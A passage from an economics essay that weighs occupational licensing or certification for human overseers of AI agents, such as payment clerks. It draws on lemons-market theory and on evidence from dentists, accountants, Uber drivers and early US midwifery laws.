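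*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of why buyers might need help. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad car, or "lemon", but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. In Akerlof's example, no car sells at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to the buyers than to its owner.

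The same arithmetic applies to overseers. Suppose the amounts they could earn in other jobs are spread evenly between €0 and €2,000 a week, and each overseer is worth one and a half times that amount to a firm that cannot tell them apart. If the firm offers €1,000, only people who could earn less than that elsewhere accept. On average, they could earn €500 elsewhere and are worth €750 to the firm, so it loses money. The firm loses money on every other offer up to €2,000 for the same reason.

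Leland's *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) examines whether a minimum standard can repair such a market. In the example, it can. If a perfect test excluded everyone whose other earnings were below about €667, an offer of €2,000 would attract all the rest, who would be worth €2,000 on average, so the firm would break even. But a bar at €1,500 would also exclude many people worth hiring. Leland expected a profession that sets its own standard to set it too high.

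According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland's model implies that a minimum standard does the most good where buyers care a lot about quality, higher prices do little to reduce demand, and better quality costs little to provide. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that a lemons market may or may not justify a standard. Some of Leland's conclusions fail if better suppliers do not give up more than worse ones by entering the market. That could matter here, because someone good at spotting an agent's mistakes may not have other well-paid options, as a good fraud investigator does.

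In the example, a voluntary certificate with the same pass mark would work as well as a licence, because the firm could hire people who held it. Leland preferred certification to licensing because it leaves buyers free to choose a cheaper, uncertified supplier.

### Making people train

When buyers can judge only the average quality of a group, anyone who improves mostly raises the group's reputation. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) models this problem. In the model, workers cannot prove that they have trained, so their pay reflects the average training in the occupation, and each trains too little unless the law requires more.

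Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treats a licence as a compulsory investment in training. Trained people can do good work with less effort, so they do it more often. Shapiro found that compulsory training may bring a net benefit if buyers cannot observe how much training a person has. If buyers can observe this, compulsory training makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Certification has a drawback too, because people may overtrain to impress buyers.

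An employer can easily see whether an overseer has taken a course, and can pay for one, but will find it much harder to tell whether the course taught anything. Making a course compulsory helps only if the course works, and lectures on AI errors have a poor record.

Shapiro also found that licensing tends to benefit buyers who value quality highly at the expense of those who do not. A hospital might welcome a larger supply of well-trained overseers, but a firm that mainly wants to catch €50 duplicate invoices would have to pay for the same training.

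### Giving overseers something to lose

A clerk who approves a €48,000 fraud probably cannot repay it. Svorny (1997) argues in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* that a licence is useful where people can escape fines, for example through bankruptcy. If licensed work pays more than the alternatives, losing the licence means losing years of extra income. A licensing board can exclude a careless clerk from the whole occupation, whereas an employer can only dismiss the clerk from one job.

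In Svorny's argument, the extra income comes from restricting entry, or from a poorly paid apprenticeship that people make up for through higher pay later. Certification cannot sustain this income, because uncertified competitors would push pay back down. The higher pay that critics count as a cost of licensing is therefore part of what makes the threat of losing a license effective.

The threat of losing a licence may still be weak. Suppose a clerk's licence is worth €40,000 in future income, 1% of the payments an agent proposes are fraudulent, and the board revokes the licence for one in every hundred frauds that the clerk lets through. Skipping a check that would have exposed any fraud then costs the clerk €4 on average. If a better agent proposes only one fraudulent payment in a thousand, skipping the check costs 40 cents. A backlog of forty requests and an impatient manager probably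 influence the clerk more than the risk of losing the licence.

Boards' record gives little reason to expect them to revoke licences more often. According to an Econlib encyclopedia entry, licensing agencies usually pursue unlicensed practitioners more eagerly than they discipline licensed ones, partly because professionals are reluctant to report colleagues. If boards did punish licence holders often, but only for missed frauds, the false alarm rate would probably rise.

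### Friedman and Stigler on who benefits

Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, doubted that licensing raised quality even in medicine. If licensing reduces the number of doctors, some patients get treatment from unqualified people or none at all. The average quality of care among licensed doctors' patients leaves those people out, and Friedman compared using it to judging a treatment only by the patients who survived.

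An average over only the actions that licensed overseers review would be misleading in the same way. A shortage of licensed overseers could mean longer queues for each one, or no human review at all. The EU's AI Act probably doesn't require a human approver for the agent that pays suppliers, so its owner could respond to the cost of a licensed clerk by removing the clerk. In a similar example from Svorny, if licensing makes electricians expensive, more people may do their own wiring and cause fires. A licence requirement is safer where the law also requires someone to oversee the agent.

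Friedman also thought that people already in an occupation would end up controlling entry to it. Barbers, for example, care intensely about the rules for their trade, which their customers rarely think about. Certification limits the damage, because customers can turn to uncertified barbers if certified ones become too expensive. His argument has had little effect on legislators. US licensing has expanded greatly over the past 60 years, according to a podcast from the Hoover Institution (2026).

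In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) generalized the political point, hypothesizing that every occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. His evidence was weak. More than half of the estimated effects in his comparison of US states were not statistically significant, and an article in ProMarket calls the analysis crude.

Stigler argued that businesses have reason to oppose licences for people they employ, and found that members of licensed occupations worked for businesses less often than members of unlicensed ones. Svorny reports that hospitals and physicians, who employ nurses, lobbied hardest against licensing them. Most overseers of AI agents will presumably be employees, and they do not yet form an organised occupation, so pressure for a licence may come from groups other than overseers and their employers. Companies that sell courses would gain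 from a licence, as would existing professions that want to reserve the work for their members.

Some supporters of licensing will have better motives than profit. The blog Conversable Economist describes licensing campaigns as coalitions of "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that favoured restrictions on alcohol, the first on moral grounds and the second for profit. Grandfathering helps hold such a coalition together. Kleiner and Soltas point out that grandfathering puts the cost of a new requirement on later entrants, which helps explain why people already in the job often support licensing.

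### Why an employer differs from a patient

A patient who has one operation, under anaesthetic, can't easily judge the surgeon, but an employer can judge an overseer by keeping a record of every request they approved or rejected and comparing it with what happened next. Svorny concludes that licensing dental and physician assistants looks redundant where the employer can judge their work and has a strong legal reason to do so, and the same reasoning applies to many overseers.

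But a record of every decision does not necessarily show who is good. Suppose two clerks each face 12 frauds a year, and one catches 70% on average and the other 50%. Even if the employer eventually discovers every fraud, the weaker clerk has about a one in five chance of catching at least as many as the stronger one in a given year. An employer can easily solve this problem by adding a hundred seeded faults to each clerk's queue.

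A small firm may lack the expertise to design a test for people who oversee AI agents, and no firm has a record of an applicant's work elsewhere. An outside examination would help with both problems, though a voluntary certificate could supply the same information.

### Harm to people outside the contract

An employer who knows how good each overseer is may still choose a bad one. Suppose a better overseer would cost a company an extra €20,000 a year and prevent €50,000 of harm, of which only €10,000 falls on the company. The company saves money by not hiring that overseer, but society loses €30,000. Neither more information nor certification solves this problem, because the company can knowingly hire someone uncertified.

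Friedman accepted this kind of argument in principle. He gave the example of an incompetent physician who starts an epidemic and so harms people who never agreed to the treatment, but he still concluded that medicine should not require a licence. Kleiner and Soltas give the example of passers-by at a building site. Their estimates of the costs and benefits of licensing assume that no such harm occurs, but they say that such harm may justify a licence in some occupations.

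Harm to outsiders also limits a more recent argument against standards. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* concludes that a minimum standard lowers overall welfare by reducing the supply of skill. Berk, a co-author, told Stanford GSB (2018) that prices already fall to reflect the risk of hiring a charlatan. The lower price compensates the customer who takes that risk, but not an outsider such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car.

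The case for a licence is therefore weak for the accounts clerk, whose mistakes mostly cost the employer money. It is stronger for someone who oversees an agent that drives cars or ranks job applicants, because mistakes there can harm outsiders. That harm justifies some rule, but not necessarily a licence. A company that had to pay for all the harm would have its own reason to hire a better overseer, provided that victims could prove their case and the company could afford to pay.

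### Questions for the sponsor of a proposal

A sponsor may be relying on only one of these benefits, and each needs different evidence.

| Expected benefit | Questions for the sponsor |
|---|---|
| Keeping out weak candidates | What share will fail? How closely do scores predict detection and false alarm rates at work? |
| Making people train | What shows that the required training improves detection? Why do employers not already provide it? |
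| Telling buyers whom to trust | Which employers cannot test overseers themselves? Why would a voluntary certificate not be enough for them? |
| Giving overseers something to lose | How will the board learn of missed errors, and how often will it act? Will it also count false alarms? |
| Protecting outsiders | Who bears the harm, and why does liability not already make the company careful? Could the company respond by removing the overseer? |

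## Whether licensing entry has improved the quality of work

Economists have mostly found that stricter licensing rules do not measurably improve the quality of work. The main exception comes from the United States between 1900 and 1940, when fewer women died in childbirth after states began to license midwives. One reason may be that midwives had no rules before licensing, whereas most other studies compare a strict licence with a looser one.

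### What reviews of the evidence have found

Janna Johnson's "Occupational Licensing in the United States", in the winter 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, surveys the field. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, cites it for the view that existing evidence does not support the standard argument for licensing, which is that it keeps out poor providers. This is a one-line summary by someone who wants to remove licensing barriers. Even if it is accurate, many licences could still help a little without anyone having managed to measure it.

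A 2015 report by the White House and two US government departments reviewed 12 studies and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2. The Regulatory Review's *Do Occupational Licenses Keep Consumers Safer?* (2015) gives that count, and Center for Health Journalism's *License Overdrive* quotes the same line from the report, so the figure is accurate. But it is weak evidence for a general rule, because half of the 12 studies were about teachers. A simple count also gives a small, imprecise study as much weight as a large one, and treats a study with a positive but uncertain estimate as finding no improvement.

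Furman (2016), then chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, presented the report's findings in *Prepared Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. He acknowledged that researchers had studied only a few specific licensing requirements, but said most of the evidence showed no gain from stricter ones. He thought the argument for a licence was strongest where bad work can do serious harm or customers cannot judge the work beforehand, and gave pilots and physicians as examples.

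The effect of a licence is hardest to study in those occupations, because researchers usually need to compare states that require a licence with states that do not. Furman cites an estimate that over 1,100 occupations needed a licence, certificate or registration somewhere in the US, but that all 50 states regulated fewer than 60 of them. Every state requires surgeons to be licensed, for example, so economists cannot compare them with unlicensed surgeons in another state. The evidence therefore comes disproportionately from occupations where legislators disagree about whether a licence is needed, and where a licence probably does less good.

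Even within one occupation, studies usually compare stricter licensing rules with looser ones, rather than licensing with no licensing. Brookings (2015) makes this point, though it agrees that the research offers little evidence that stricter rules improve service. The distinction matters a lot for a new licence, because introducing an examination can have a much larger effect than tightening one. The entry examination in the earlier example failed 30% of candidates and raised average performance by about 0.15 standard deviations. Failing 35% instead would add only another 0.02. A researcher who studied only the increase from 30% to 35% would probably find no effect, and would be wrong to conclude that the examination itself was useless.

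### Tougher rules for dentists, accountants and teachers

Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with different dentist licensing rules. According to *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020), recruits from the strictest states had no better dental health than those from states with looser requirements, although there was some evidence that basic dental work cost more in the strict states. An earlier study of naval recruits also found little sign of a benefit.

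The comparison is strong in that it measures the condition of people's teeth rather than their opinions of the dentist. It also includes recruits who rarely saw a dentist, which avoids the flaw Friedman complained of, judging a licence only by the customers who can still afford the service. But the result combines two effects. Stricter rules could have produced better dentists while raising prices enough to keep some families away, leaving the average recruit no better off. A hospital legally required to have an overseer would get the better overseer and could not go without one because of the price, so the combined effect matters mainly for a firm that may drop its overseer.

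The 150-hour rule for US accountants raised the education required for a licence from 120 to 150 credit hours, adding roughly a fifth year at university. Barrios (2022) looked at how quickly accountants won promotion and how long they stayed at their firms. The extra year made no difference to either, according to *Appendix C*, a list of studies compiled by the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing rules. Meehan and Stephenson (2020) found no effect of the rule on pass rates or scores in the licensing exam.

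Promotion is an imperfect measure of quality, since a firm may promote people for bringing in clients. Still, the two results together count against any proposal that measures an overseer's preparation in hours of study. They have no bearing on the accountants' examination, because candidates had to pass it under both versions of the rule.

Studies of teachers can measure quality by pupils' test scores, which are closer to what the public wants from a teacher than promotion is to what it wants from an accountant. Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008) used data from New York City to study what certification reveals about a teacher's effectiveness. The Institute for Justice records their finding as no effect on pupils' scores. It records a positive effect for a study by Boyd and colleagues that also used pupils' scores, from the same city and year. Several other studies of teachers on the list have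 mixed results.

If teachers with and without a certificate get similar results, the certificate is a poor guide for a head teacher choosing between two applicants. Abolishing the requirement could still change teaching, because different people might then apply. Conversely, if certified overseers of AI agents caught more errors, they might have been more careful to begin with. Requiring everyone else to take the course would then achieve little.

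### Uber drivers with and without a licence

*Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) uses Uber's records to compare licensed and unlicensed drivers in two settings. In New Jersey, drivers based in New York City, who need an occupational licence, pick up passengers alongside New Jersey drivers, who do not. In Houston, every Uber driver needed a licence and a fingerprint check until May 2017, when a new Texas law overrode the city's rules and allowed unlicensed drivers to join.

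Uber's software assigns trips to the closest driver, so the researchers could compare trips where a licensed driver was closest and an unlicensed driver second closest with trips where the order was reversed. Which driver is closer is mostly luck, so the passengers and routes should be similar. The researchers measured quality using passengers' star ratings and sensor data on how drivers drove.

Hall and colleagues found no consistent evidence that licensing improved either outcome. In Houston, they found no difference in these outcomes between drivers who joined after the change and those who were previously licensed, even though the two groups differed markedly in age and experience.

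An earlier version of the work, a 2022 dissertation by co-author Hicks, covers the same two settings and shows how the results can conflict. CLEAR's *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States* is a US Labor Department review of that dissertation.

| Where the trips took place | Trips by licensed drivers | Trips by unlicensed drivers | Licensed drivers' ratings | Licensed drivers' hard braking |
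|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 481,474 | 983,114 | Lower | Less |
| Houston | 83,415 | 80,733 | Higher | More |

Differences between the drivers are a more likely explanation than the licence itself for gentler braking in one place and sharper braking in the other. CLEAR rated the causal evidence as low in both settings for that reason. Matching passengers to drivers by chance doesn't remove these differences, because drivers don't obtain licences by chance. In Houston, the gap in experience between the two groups was too large for statistical adjustment to remove. Further checks in the 2026 paper, including instrumental variables (a technique for separating cause from correlation), did not show a consistent benefit either.

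Hall worked at Uber, which presumably prefers light regulation, when an early draft circulated. Hicks and Kleiner were not under contract with the company. Morris Kleiner, a labour economist, also co-wrote the dentist study and, with Soltas, the welfare analysis, so these findings are less independent of one another than they look.

What the New York licence requires matters more for AI oversight than who paid whom. Drivers must take a defensive driving course, a class on wheelchair-accessible vehicles and a 24-hour course on driving for hire, and pass a fingerprint check. The licence costs at least $2,000. The unlicensed drivers presumably held an ordinary driving licence, so they had already passed a driving test. The Uber result is therefore evidence against adding courses and background checks for people who have already shown that they can do the job. Accounts clerks differ from these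 drivers because no law requires them to show that they can spot a forged invoice.

### What ratings and small samples miss

Recent studies rely heavily on consumer ratings, which are easy to collect in large numbers. Farronato and colleagues studied people who hire home-improvement workers online, such as painters and interior designers. The Institute for Justice reports no effect of licensing on these customers' satisfaction or hiring decisions. Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026), in *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, used a sample of 15 million US establishments across 38 occupations and found that licensing requirements were generally not associated with higher ratings, and in some cases were associated with lower ones.

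The second study is very broad, but it reports only associations. If states are quicker to license occupations that attract complaints, licensing will be associated with low ratings even where it improves the work. The Institute for Humane Studies, which promotes classical liberal ideas, funded the study.

A more basic problem is that customers can rate only what they notice. They can tell whether a painter was late or spilled paint, but not whether an electrician left a fault in the wall that will start a fire years later. A manager's opinion of an overseer could be even less reliable, because a clerk who approves everything keeps the queue short and looks efficient until someone discovers a fraud.

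One indirect measure is more favourable to licensing. Kleiner and Soltas estimated that customers' greater willingness to pay for licensed work offset 80% of the increase in prices. Customers apparently thought licensed work was better, though the licence may only have reassured them.

Sensor data don't depend on anyone's opinion, but disasters are too rare for the data to show whether licensing prevents them. Suppose one Uber trip in 100,000 ends in a serious crash and a licence prevents a fifth of those crashes, which would be a large benefit. The expected number of crashes over the 481,474 New Jersey trips by licensed drivers would fall from about 4.8 to 3.9. That difference would be indistinguishable from chance, even in one of the largest samples in this field. Hard braking happens often enough to measure, but it is an ambiguous sign of bad driving because a driver may also brake hard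 to avoid a crash.

Small improvements are hard to detect even when errors are fairly common. In the earlier example, an examination that failed three in ten candidates raised the share of frauds that clerks caught from 70% to about 71.5%. A researcher would need at least 14,400 frauds handled by tested clerks and another 14,400 handled by untested ones to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. Allowing for differences between individual clerks raises the number further. Yet the improvement would be worth about €86,000 annually to a firm facing 120 frauds a year of €48,000 each.

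A null result therefore means little without its margin of error. Ruling out any benefit larger than half a percentage point is informative for a legislator, but if researchers can only rule out benefits above 20 points, the licence could still be well worth having. This uncertainty is a weaker defence for supporters who promise that a licence will transform oversight, because effects that large should have shown up more often than they have.

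### Early midwifery laws and maternal deaths

In 1900, doctors attended about half of US births, and midwives, mostly without formal training, attended most of the rest. Around 700 women died for every 100,000 live births. Nearly half of those deaths were from childbed fever, an infection that birth attendants could carry from one mother to the next. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require midwives to be licensed.

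Anderson and colleagues used the different starting dates as a natural experiment. They compared the change in maternal deaths when a state introduced a licence with the change over the same years in states whose rules stayed the same. Their basic model is:

ln(M) = β₀ + β₁L + state effect + year effect + error

M is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in a given state and year, and L is 1 if the state required a licence and 0 if it did not. The state effect accounts for permanent differences in risk between states, and the year effect accounts for national changes, such as the introduction of antibacterial sulfa drugs in 1937. The estimate of β₁ was −0.076, which means the maternal death rate fell by about 7.3% where a state introduced a licence (e^−0.076 ≈ 0.927). The estimate stayed between −0.075 and −0.080 after adding controls for population, other health laws, water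 and milk quality, and each state's existing trend.

Licensing could directly affect only the births that midwives attended, about 40% of the total before the First World War. If the whole reduction came from those births, the death rate in them fell by roughly 18%. The figure is rough because it assumes that licensing did not change how many women used a midwife.

Several checks support the result. Maternal deaths were not already falling in the year before a law took effect. If doctors and midwives were simply learning more about hygiene everywhere, tetanus and blood infections unconnected with childbirth should have declined too, but they did not. Deaths also did not rise under the other headings that attendants sometimes used to conceal a maternal death. Separate data from cities and towns showed a reduction of 19% to 22%, or 6.7% after allowing for local trends. I would put more weight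 on the smaller estimate, though it is less certain statistically.

The breakdown below, with percentages converted from the paper's logarithms, is especially relevant to anyone designing a licence.

| Group | Estimated change in maternal deaths |
|---|---|
| States where basic instruction was enough for a licence | −4.9% |
| States that required an examination | −4.6% |
| States that required graduation from a midwifery school | −12.6% |
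| Deaths from childbed fever | −8.1% |
| Deaths from other causes | −6.9% |
| Urban areas | −8.6% |
| Rural areas | −3.5% (not statistically significant) |

Requiring an examination as well as basic instruction made no detectable difference. The school requirement looks more effective, but the differences between the three kinds of requirement could be due to chance, and each kind covers only five to eight states. A South Carolina health official said that basic instruction consisted "principally of what not to do, and the simple rules for ordinary cleanliness", and midwives there also had to attend four births under a nurse's supervision. Mississippi judged applicants partly on their reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. The fall in deaths from causes other than fever suggests that midwives learned to recognise complications and call for help in time.

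The difference between urban and rural areas is probably due to enforcement, which by many accounts was much stricter in cities. New York City could inspect a midwife's home and equipment at any time. Some states exempted midwives who had already practised for a certain number of years, which may help explain why the estimated benefit was larger five years after a law than in its first two years.

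By 1935 midwives attended only 11% to 13% of births, so if licensing them explains the fall in maternal deaths, its effect on all maternal deaths should have shrunk by about two thirds. The estimate fell by only about a quarter, from 8.4 log points before 1920 to 6.1 afterwards. Much of the discrepancy may be because later adopters included southern states, where midwives still attended many births, especially those of Black mothers. The researchers found larger effects in states with large Black populations, which is consistent with this.

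Friedman's objection to licensing is weaker here than usual. The study counts deaths among all mothers, including any who could not find or afford a licensed midwife, and deaths still fell. The number of professional midwives also did not measurably drop, although no figures exist for the neighbours and relatives who helped at births informally.

There is less evidence that later changes to the rules improved care. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which requiring doctors to supervise certified nurse-midwives made no difference to birth weight or to injuries during birth. Kiser used data from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began licensing midwives who are not nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, with little sign of any effect on the health of mothers or infants. Licensing there gave women more choice of provider, so finding no harm could count as a success. Law and Kim (2005)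 linked stricter entry rules for physicians to fewer maternal deaths, but they had data for only two years, 1920 and 1930.

### How closely AI oversight resembles early midwifery

The law rarely sets any entry test for people who oversee AI agents, as was the case for midwives before the licensing laws. A first licence would therefore be a bigger change than requiring another year of university for accountants, and the many null results may understate what it could do.

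Midwives also had little chance to learn from their own mistakes. About 650 mothers died per 100,000 births, or roughly one in 154. Licensed midwives in southern states attended four or five births a year, so on average each would have seen one death in more than 30 years. An instructor could teach them in an afternoon what they would never have worked out from experience. An overseer of a reliable agent also has little chance to learn from mistakes, especially if nobody tells them when they have let an error through.

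Midwives could guard against the biggest danger, infection, by washing their hands before every birth, whether or not they suspected it. Much of an overseer's work, by contrast, is noticing which action is bad, and lectures have a poor record of teaching that. Payment clerks do have a routine similar to handwashing. A clerk who calls the supplier on the number already on file whenever bank details change will stop a forged change without having to suspect it. But this habit is harder to keep up for a clerk with forty requests waiting in an afternoon than handwashing was for a midwife with five births a year.

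The clerk's employer could also impose that rule immediately and program the payment system to block the transfer until someone has made the call. Most midwives worked alone in people's homes, with no employer to train or check them. Licensing let the state find them, instruct them and stop those who ignored the rules. A freelance overseer with many small clients is in a similar position, unlike a clerk in a large firm.

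North Carolina required midwives to wash their hands years before it required a licence in 1935, so a state can impose a useful habit without licensing. Anderson and colleagues count North Carolina as unlicensed in those years, and their estimates cannot show whether handwashing rules and free instruction would have saved as many lives without licences. The same doubt applies to a proposed licence for overseers if its benefit would come mainly from a few safe habits.

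Childbed fever spread in much the same way in 1940 as in 1900, so what a midwife learned at the start of her career stayed true. AI agents change within months, so a list of one agent's typical mistakes will soon be out of date, though advice such as "call someone when you are unsure" will still apply.

Researchers could measure the effect of the midwifery laws only because states adopted them at different times and recorded maternal deaths before and after. There is no comparable record of the errors that overseers miss. A government could test its licence by introducing it in some regions first and having employers in every region give their overseers the same seeded faults, starting before the rule took effect. If each clerk checked work containing 100 seeded faults, and clerks differed as much as in the earlier example, about 830 clerks in each group would be enough to detect even the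 1.5-point improvement, provided the regions were otherwise alike.

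## How far licensing restricts entry, and who sets the rules

Licensing usually raises pay, and it probably leaves fewer people in the occupation. A smaller workforce is the bigger worry for AI oversight, because each overseer would have a longer queue if there were too few of them.

### Pay and the number of workers

Kleiner and Soltas studied occupations that some US states license and others do not, such as electricians, who need a licence in Arizona but not in New Mexico. The researchers checked whether an occupation paid more and employed fewer people in states where more of its members held licences, after allowing for what was normal for that occupation and for that state. The method works only if states' choices of which occupations to license are more or less arbitrary.

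They estimated that fully licensing an occupation raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3% but reduces employment by 29%, so total hours worked fall by about 27%. If overseers' total hours fell that much and agents made as many requests as before, each request would get about 27% less human time. In the earlier example, the 1.5-point gain from the entry examination would be cancelled if hurrying made clerks miss just over 2% of the frauds they would otherwise have caught.

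The average US licence requires 362 days of education, an exam and almost $300 in fees, according to R Street's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026). A short exam for overseers of AI agents would probably deter fewer people than these requirements do.

Other researchers have mostly found smaller increases in pay. The economist Dodini, quoted in Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries*, compared the same occupation on either side of state borders. Hartley and Kleiner's *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (2026) combined existing surveys with new ones from countries such as India and Mexico. Pagliero and Koumenta's *Occupational Licensing in the European Union* attributed a third of the pay difference to restricted entry and the rest to the licence's value as a signal of skill. The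 Mercatus Center's *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* looked at the number of restrictions on each occupation between 2017 and 2022.

The sociologist Beth Redbird came to the opposite conclusion. Northwestern University's press release, *New examination of occupational licensing contradicts decades of research* (2017), says she searched 30 years of statutes from all 50 states and found that after a state licensed an occupation, pay fell slightly and the number of workers rose.

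| Source | Comparison | Difference in pay | Difference in number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiner and Soltas | Fully licensed and unlicensed occupations, across US states | +15% | −29% |
| Dodini, quoted by Reason | The same occupation across a state border | About +8% | Not given |
| Hartley and Kleiner | Licensed and similar unlicensed workers in 44 countries | +6% to +19% | Not given |
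| Pagliero and Koumenta | Licensed and unlicensed workers in the EU | +4% | Not given |
| *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* | A 10% increase in restrictions | +3.3% | −4.4% |
| Redbird | Before and after a state's licensing law | −0.19% to −1.23% | More than +7% |

Redbird's explanation is that a licence creates formal routes into an occupation, which particularly help people from historically disadvantaged groups. This could well apply to overseers, since there is currently no obvious way to become one.

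The studies also measure licensing differently. Redbird counted an occupation as licensed once the law passed, whereas Kleiner and Soltas used the share of workers who held a licence. A new law often exempts people already in the job, so the number of workers may not fall for years. States may also be quicker to license an occupation that is already growing, so some of the later growth might have happened anyway. Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018), in *A Response to "New Closed Shop"*, defended the usual finding that licensing raises pay and reduces employment. Kleiner co-wrote several of these works, so the Dodini and EU results are useful as separate checks. They support the increase in pay, but the 29% fall in employment is much less certain.

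### Who bears the cost

Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing destroys about 12% of an occupation's surplus, the benefit that workers and customers get from the work beyond what it costs them. Workers bear about 70% of the loss because the increase in their pay covers only about 60% of the cost of the required training. People outside the occupation may lose too. Dodini found that earnings across all occupations were 1.6% to 2.3% lower where the share of licensed workers among people with similar skills was 10 percentage points higher. One possible reason is that people who cannot get the licence compete for other jobs.

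These estimates do not cover occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, or occupations that no state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas extrapolated to both groups and estimated that a licence raises what customers will pay by 50% in the first, enough to make licensing worthwhile, and by nothing in the second. No state yet licenses overseers of AI agents, but this is mainly because the job is new, so the estimate of zero is a poor guide to what their licence would be worth.

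### Doctors and the limit on training places

If a licence requires training, a limited number of training places can restrict entry even when the examination is easy. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) reports that the US population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for every place. The US has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

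Medical graduates must train in a hospital residency, and a hospital that wants more residents needs permission from a committee made up mainly of doctors. In the better-paid specialties, applicants have outnumbered places for decades.

Poor forecasting also kept the number of doctors down. In 1981, a committee advising Congress predicted a surplus of 145,000 doctors by 2000, and Congress stopped subsidising medical schools. In 2005, the committee's successor predicted a shortage of 85,000 by 2020. Anyone who fixed the number of training places for overseers would have to guess how many people will be needed to oversee AI agents in five years, which is surely harder than predicting the demand for doctors.

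Doctors have since lost some of their control. In 27 states, nurse practitioners may now diagnose and treat patients independently. The average wait for a family doctor barely changed between 2009 and 2022, from 20.3 days to 20.6, despite predicted shortages. Gottlieb and Nicholson think substitutes such as nurse practitioners help explain this. The closest substitute for a human overseer is an automated check. A law that reserved every approval for licence holders would rule out this substitute, even for actions where it is more accurate than people.

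### Moving between states and working remotely

Licences also discourage people from moving, but less than critics once thought. Johnson and Kleiner (2018), in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, studied 22 occupations that every US state licenses. People in these occupations moved between states 28% less often than other workers. Many, such as barbers and lawyers, would have lost local customers by moving, so licensing was not the only possible reason for the difference.

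To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at people who had moved at least 50 miles and lived outside the state where they were born. The gap shrank to 5% overall, and was 7% for occupations with exams that differed between states and 2% for those with only national exams. The comparison still does not prove that licences caused the gap. A figure of 36% for occupations with state exams still circulates, but it comes from an earlier draft by Johnson and Kleiner.

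Remote overseers have a different problem, because their work crosses state lines even if they never move. Suppose someone in Ohio reviews the actions of an agent that a Texas company sells to customers in all 50 states. A law could require a licence from the state where the overseer sits, where the company is based or where the affected customer lives. If it went by where the customer lives, the overseer might need 50 licences. At almost $300 each, the fees would come to nearly $15,000, and the overseer could have to pass 50 exams.

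A shared national exam would avoid most of this if states also recognised one another's licences. Registered nurses already have an agreement that lets them practise across state lines without another licence. A study that Johnson and Kleiner cite found that the agreement did not affect how much nurses worked or moved. Remote overseers might gain more from such an agreement because they could serve several states in one afternoon. Companies could also hire overseers abroad, a practice already disputed for the remote assistants of driverless cars.

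### How licensing laws begin

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) records when states and the federal government began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. Licensing laws covered about 5% of the workforce in 1950 and cover more than 20% today.

Concern for the public explains part of this growth. States were more likely to license work in which mistakes have serious consequences for customers, and they tended to license it earlier. But over time, licensing spread to less risky and less complex work.

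Self-interest also explains part of why occupations become regulated. Carollo and colleagues used European immigration before and around the First World War as a natural experiment. New arrivals tended to settle near earlier migrants from the same country and to work in particular occupations, so some local occupations faced far more new competition than others. Those occupations were more likely to become regulated. This also lends some support to the idea that the occupations that grew in Redbird's study were already growing before they were licensed.

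Organised lobbying made a large difference to whether states regulated an occupation. Across nine major occupations, the probability of regulation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after a state professional association was founded. Overseers have no comparable associations yet, but legislators worried about AI might act before overseers organise, because in recent decades the timing of new laws has depended less on the size of the occupation and more on state politics.

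More than half of the certification and registration rules in the data eventually became licences, and states seldom repealed a licence. State certification may therefore be a less cautious first step than it looks. A legislator who wants certification to stay voluntary should probably give the law an expiry date, so that its supporters have to defend it again with evidence.

### How licensing boards behave

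US states usually leave the detailed rules and the discipline of licence holders to a board drawn largely from the occupation. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, attended dozens of board meetings in Tennessee for *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She said in an interview with the Hoover Institution that most members are volunteers who work full-time in the occupation and spend a few days a quarter on the board. She said boards typically also have one to three members of the public, who often know little about the occupation or regulation.

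Allensworth read a year of disciplinary decisions by several licensing boards. Some boards were ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work than on one about the harm the licence was supposedly meant to prevent. Auctioneers, for example, had told Allensworth that their licence prevents fraud, but their board tended to dismiss customers' complaints of fraud as business disputes. Part of the gap may exist because it is easier to prove that someone lacks a licence than that someone lied. However, most complaints about unlicensed work came from competitors.

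The medical board was lenient for different reasons. It gave doctors second, third and even fourth chances after serious misconduct, partly because removing a doctor wastes expensive training and leaves patients with less care. Board members also identified with colleagues who had made mistakes. A board of overseers might similarly sympathise, often rightly, with a clerk who missed a forged invoice at the end of a long shift.

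Entry requirements tend to grow. One Tennessee board raised the supervised experience required of drug and alcohol counsellors from 1,500 hours to 3,000, then 6,000. Allensworth thinks board members care at least as much about their occupation's status as about money. At some meetings, a representative of the professional association offered to rewrite the rules for the board, and the members, who were busy volunteers, accepted.

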